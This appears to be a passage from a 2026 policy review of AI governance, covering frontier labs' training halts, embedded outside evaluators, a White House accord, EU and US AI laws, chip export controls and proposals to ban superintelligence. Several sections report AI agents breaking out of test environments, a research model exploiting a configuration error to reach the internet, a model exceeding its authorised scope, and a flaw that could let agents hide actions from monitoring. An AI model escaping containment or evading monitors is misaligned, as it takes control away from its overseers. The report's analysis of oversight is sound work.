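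| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during its own tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | OpenAI also paused work, after its own incident | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | No matching halt | A security overhaul |
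| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's public release, planned for October | Open-ended | No; Anthropic released new models in November | No end reported |
| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | The launch of a Muse model | Not reported | No matching delay | Not reported |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No matching delay | Anthropic will decide |

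OpenAI described its August halt in a post called *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic gave its own account on 31 August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay the same month but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

OpenAI halted training twice in a short period. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Either the August repairs were incomplete or OpenAI had not looked for this kind of weakness. To its credit, the company noticed the problem quickly and stopped much more of its work the second time.

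OpenAI also set itself a harder test before restarting training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

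### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Like the biologists who asked for the recombinant DNA pause, they worked on the technology themselves, but their employers decided whether the work continued. Amodei took up the phrase in September and set out three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that an employee has. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
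2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. They could let outsiders check a later promise to slow down, but they do not slow development themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that passing laws takes time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together.

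Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", which endorsed no specific policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Coordination between governments met more resistance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

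Some critics objected to who was making the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that an industry in this position should police itself.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

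- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of reports

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train new models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line from the accord saying that it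 may make sense to turn these steps into laws as the technology develops.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the past, outside evaluators mainly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo carries out embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

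The companies and their prospective evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* in The Indian Express. Both companies disputed parts of this account. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. This is a commercial version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control, since information that shows whether a model is dangerous can also help a competitor build it.

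Anthropic then softened its position. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted text.

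Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

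OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks and terms differ:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to and can withhold information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
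| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord but did not mention that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine.

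The terms contain some real protections. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unflattering, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

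Employees also need to feel safe when they talk to evaluators. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would make any evaluation less useful. Employees' willingness to speak matters as much as access to computers, because the Soviet and Iranian weapons programmes came to light through defectors and exiles.

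Time is another constraint. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as less reliable than human researchers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

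### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced a further restriction. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable, though work on safety and security is exempt (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The company will also move more than 100 additional people to safety and security work, and Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

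Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

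Outsiders cannot easily check the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, observes that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October. The developer accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

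Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is broader than the pledge the company dropped in February, but it has no threshold, test or deadline. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be safe, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were not.

### Two readings of the record

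On a generous reading, companies hold back when something goes wrong. The largest developers ignored a public request to pause in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work. Nearly all of this restraint came after Anthropic had removed its written promise. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. Good practice also spread, since OpenAI promised almost at once to match the embedded evaluators.

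On the harsher reading, the halts were short, the companies decided for themselves when to end them, and competition continued throughout. OpenAI's training stopped for days or weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident. As far as the public record shows, no company stopped work because a rival had. Investors did not seem to regard Anthropic's delay as a serious cost. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although the company was also joining a stock index that day.

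The timing and length of the training halts fit the harsher reading better, although the halts were more than publicity, as the generous reading holds. Norms may not be the only reason for them, because an AI system that breaks into another company's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California was suing OpenAI by November. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake, since no incident preceded it, but six weeks is a modest sacrifice. No company has yet stopped training for many months while a competitor overtook it.

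Embedded evaluators may be the most important change, because they give outsiders some way to check a company's claims. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had nothing comparable in its first decade. METR has already published a finding that AI assistance nearly doubled how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which gives the public some idea of how much a waiting period might matter. But an evaluator who finds a serious danger can only report it, and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to admit evaluators. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public, and he wants governments to make the rules compulsory.

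## Laws, narrow bans and chip export controls applied to AI

Governments already have some compulsory rules on AI. The European Union bans certain uses, the United States restricts exports of the chips used to train AI models, and both Europe and several American states regulate the companies that build the largest models. None of these measures forbids superintelligence, though a bill before Congress would.

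### Uses that Europe forbids

The EU's AI Act regulates most of the systems it treats as dangerous but bans a few practices outright. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The bans listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* cover social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour), emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time biometric identification in public places (recognising passers-by from their faces or other bodily features). The last ban applies only to law enforcement and has narrow exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*.

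Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?* ("Does an algorithm pick the workers to dismiss?") explains that the workplace ban prohibits employers from using software that infers anger or impatience from a call-centre worker's face or voice, even if they describe the purpose as training or better morale. Medical and safety uses, such as detecting a drowsy driver, are exempt.

Regulators have been slow to check compliance. The Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen published *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* ("First inspections for prohibited AI practices completed") in September 2026, 19 months after the bans took effect. Its inspections covered telemarketing, among other industries. There may have been so little enforcement because companies obeyed, because few had wanted to use the banned practices anyway, or because regulators weren't checking.

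Smart glasses may be a better test, because a large company has an obvious interest in the technology. In June 2026 WIRED found that Meta had put parts of an unreleased facial recognition system for its glasses into its phone app. In December Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that some biometric features in such glasses could be illegal. Meta has not launched the feature, but the AI Act may not be the reason. Biometric Update notes that the EU's data protection law already prohibits most identification of people from biometric data.

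### The ban on "nudification" tools

Two more EU bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

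A tool is not illegal merely because someone could misuse it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, describes two ways in which a provider can break the rule:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
2. Users could foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

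The ban outlaws apps built to undress people in photographs. It allows general image generators if their safeguards work, so for general tools it is in effect a safety standard enforced by very large fines.

Lawmakers acted after the harm was clear. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* reports that Grok contributed to millions of such images, and that a German think tank linked fifty members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. Companies also lost little by complying, since they could keep selling image generators.

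It is too early to know whether the ban works. The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted in Entrevue, expects it to make such images harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards. The ban will be harder to enforce against services hosted outside Europe. The Commission has partly anticipated this by using its powers under a separate law on online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep apps that make such images off their services. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so prosecuting them is mostly left to national criminal law.

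### City bans on police facial recognition

In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Boston, Portland in Oregon and several other American cities soon did the same.

Some officers got around the bans by asking colleagues elsewhere to run facial recognition searches. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had done this at least five times and Austin's at least 13 times. By comparison, police in New York, which had no ban, used facial recognition in about 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, and New York has only about ten times as many people as San Francisco. There may have been other requests that aren't known, but the bans probably reduced routine use.

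New Orleans is the clearest failure. It banned facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 for investigations of violent crime. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that live alerts from a private camera network, which the looser rules did not permit, had contributed to dozens of arrests by the city's police. Virginia likewise replaced a near-total ban on local police use with conditional permission after about a year. Worry about crime weakened both bans, much as fear of Russia weakened the landmine treaty.

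### Public systems that governments gave up

Governments have also abandoned many AI systems that no law specifically banned. In 2022 Joanna Redden and her colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab published a study of 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. Such systems flag possible welfare fraud, for example, or predict where crime will occur.

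Agencies often stopped using a system because it did not work well enough. Lawsuits, press investigations and pressure from campaign groups also contributed, and many cancellations had several causes. In 2020, for example, a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, which combined government records to predict welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Later that year, after campaigners sued, the British Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality.

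These cases show that courts and officials can use ordinary privacy and discrimination laws to stop an AI system. But Redden's team collected only cancellations, so their total does not show what share of public systems is cancelled. They also found that challenging a system once it is in place takes a lot of work and money. A government department that drops poor software gives up far less than a company that stops developing its main product.

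### American controls on chips for China

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting exports of the hardware it needs. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and for years officials usually refused to grant one. The government also restricts exports of the machines that make these chips and, since December 2024, of the fast memory the chips need. Officials can track chips more easily than they could track encryption software.

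The chip export rules rely heavily on a measure called total processing performance. It is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. From October 2023 the main limit was 4,800.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Treatment of exports to China |
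|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then licences |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Above the limit set in January 2026 |

The H800 was legal at first because the 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both high processing speed and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept the processing speed. When officials closed that gap, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has plenty of memory, making it useful for running trained models.

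American policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, and in May it withdrew worldwide chip limits that President Biden had approved in his last days in office. In July it promised to grant the H20 licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule allows licences for chips that score below 21,000, but an outside laboratory must test them, and shipments to China may not exceed half of American sales.

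The American controls, which began as a near-ban on the best chips, have therefore become a form of moderation for all but the newest ones. Chinese officials have restricted the trade too. They discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officers had been told to stop the H200, so chips that the US approved for export may not have reached China.

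Smugglers have met some of China's demand for restricted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restrictions began. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth. Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

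### The gap between Chinese and American models

Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights. Critics of chip export controls argue that such a short gap shows the controls have failed.

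The gap between American and Chinese AI does not by itself show that the export controls worked, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Chinese companies might have drawn level or taken the lead. They could also buy AI chips legally for much of this period. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that was legal to import until October 2023. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the chip restrictions rather than money.

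Even a severe chip shortage might cause only a short delay. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued and both sides had the same methods, a developer with half its rival's computing power would reach each level about eight months later. So a control that halved China's computing power could leave a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

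Comparing each country's best models also doesn't show how many copies each country can run. A company with few chips may build a strong model but serve fewer customers and run fewer experiments. But American companies were already ahead before the October 2022 controls, so their lead does not prove that the controls worked. The controls have clearly not kept China from obtaining capable AI. They may have delayed it or reduced its use, while also giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

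### European powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

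The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the office can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

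On 29 August the office sent its first binding requests for information. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks.

The office soon had a more serious case to look into, the summer's break-ins by AI agents. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October and then asked for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* ("Europe will investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after the hacks by AI agents") reports that the replies arrived on 24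 November and that nobody had yet been penalised. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The Act's coverage of these incidents is disputed because the agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI") quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. KultureGeek points out that the Act also requires providers of high-risk models to assess dangers arising from development.

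Under the official's reading, Europe could punish a company after an escape but would have little power to prevent one. The prospect of a fine may still make companies more careful.

Checking compliance is also difficult. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

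The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The same package of amendments added the nudification ban. Legislators found it easier to ban something few respectable companies wanted to sell than to regulate systems many businesses already use.

### American state laws

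California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

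New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed an audit and reporting law for frontier developers.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could face a European fine of up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The state laws may matter more because they make companies disclose incidents and keep promises that used to be voluntary. California's has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not started, so it is too early to judge either. Their future is also uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

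### Talks on autonomous weapons

For 13 years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directly controlling them. The talks take place under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, and any of its 128 members can block a decision.

In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an international instrument. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva the next month, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

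China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and it has since defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. India has called a treaty premature and voted against a 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

Russia held up the conference's agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Early on 21 November the delegates settled for two years of work to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not become binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of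 the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

The critics have the better case, because Russia can use the same veto in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with landmines after talks in this forum disappointed them. That might stigmatise the weapons, but the armies most likely to use them could stay out. Verification would also be hard, since a software update could allow a drone that needs a human operator to work without one.

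### Changes in conduct and rules on paper

| Measure | Type | Start | Effect on conduct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bans on police facial recognition | Ban | 2019 onwards | Probably less routine use, with evasion and some repeals |
| American chip controls | Denial of an input | October 2022 | Redesigned chips, lost sales and smuggling |
| First EU bans | Ban | February 2025 | Unclear |
| California's frontier AI law | Regulation | January 2026 | Too new to judge |
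| EU enforcement on general-purpose models | Regulation | August 2026 | Companies answer binding questions |
| EU nudification ban | Ban | December 2026 | Too new to judge |
| New York's RAISE Act | Regulation | January 2027 | None yet |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | Proposal | None | None |

The chip controls have had the most visible effects. Nvidia designed new products around them, and buyers paid smugglers to get past them. This is partly because the rules with the least visible effects are mostly the newest. The chip controls also applied to a product that officials could identify and a supplier with a great deal to lose. To enforce the European bans on particular uses, a regulator has to find out what an employer's software does, which is harder to see from outside.

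None of the measures in force has yet made a leading AI company give up building a more capable model. The chip controls come closest, because they may have delayed Chinese developers, but the American government imposed them on a rival and left its own companies free to continue.

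## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence and the case against them

Several groups want governments to go beyond current rules and ban superintelligence. Their proposals differ in how they define superintelligence, what would end the ban and how to check compliance.

### From a one-sentence appeal to a draft treaty

The shortest proposal is the October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

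The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and a few prominent dissenters could keep that question unresolved for decades. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing didn't specify a judge either when they set similar conditions for using edited embryos. Vague conditions probably made it easier for people who agreed on little else to sign the statement, but a law would need to specify who decides.

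The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published its draft treaty a month later. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
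| Below 10²² operations | Allowed |

A lower limit, 10²³ operations, applies to further training of an existing model. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and developers typically achieve about 40% of that in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft also lets members sabotage or attack a project if they have credible evidence that it is aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. The team concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

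Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and freeze the development of models above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so the freeze would cover models well below today's best. After the freeze, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

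Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that had been built.

Several employees of leading AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, endorsed the bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December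 and plans to reintroduce the bill in the next session (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)).

More than 70 British parliamentarians have joined an appeal to prohibit superintelligence. The appeal is not binding, and most of the computing power that a ban would have to control is in other countries. But British law could apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

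### What polls ask and what they find

Supporters of these proposals often cite opinion polls. The results depend on the question, which the table gives in substance:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, United States, 2023 | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| ControlAI and YouGov, Britain, January 2025 | Should the law forbid the development of "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% in favour |
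| Future of Life Institute, United States, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said never, or not until proven safe and controllable |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, United States, 2025 | Should government keep safety rules even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80% yes |

The first three sponsors campaign for restrictions on AI, though they used ordinary samples of adults. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence once it was proved safe, so it doesn't show majority support for the permanent ban in Sanders's bill. Only Gallup mentioned a downside in its question, but it asked about safety rules in general.

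Small changes in a question can also affect the measured level of support. After the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, YouGov tried several wordings and found that 58–61% of Americans supported one. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a similar question the same spring but included a neutral answer option, and found 51% support.

These polls are good evidence that many people want strict limits and that a politician who proposed them would find an audience. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports Sanders as saying that voters in this year's midterm elections responded well to policies opposing the advance of AI. But the polls can't show whether China would comply with a ban, whether inspectors could detect a violation, or whether support would survive once people had to give up products they used. Germans and Italians made real sacrifices when they closed their nuclear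 plants, so public demand is sometimes strong enough to sustain a ban, but each of those countries could act alone.

### How inspectors would check a ban

*Chip production.* One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced AI chips sold outside China, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Inspectors at a few factories could count new chips, record their serial numbers and track them to declared data centres. China's own chipmakers would need inspectors too. Finding chips sold before the agreement would be harder. The 140,000 chips that smugglers probably took into China in 2024 could complete 10²⁵ operations in about two days if they were connected and all as fast as H100s.

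Satellites can identify the largest data centres from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A rough calculation shows that they are much less useful for detecting the smaller training runs that the proposals forbid. It assumes H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed and using about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
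|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A company could put 290 chips in an ordinary commercial building, and nobody could find every suitable building from the air. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ therefore depends on knowing where the chips are.

*Training runs.* The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 a way to check what declared chips have been doing:

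1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model, including the data and code.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the owner to match their fingerprints to a declared run.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

Suppose a country has a million declared chips and somebody secretly uses 2,900 of them for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors examine 1,000 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 2,900 is 1 − 0.9971^1000, or about 95%. For a run on 290 chips, the chance is only about 25%, so they would have to examine many more. Sampling declared chips also can't detect a run on undeclared ones. Recent training is also harder to distinguish from serving customers than older training was, because much of it uses reinforcement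 learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well.

The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers. Protection and a safe place to report matter more than the number of people who know about a secret project. If 500 people know and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report within a year is about 92%. But employees of a secret project share fears and loyalties, so their decisions are not independent. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, and some 16 years passed before a senior scientist defected.

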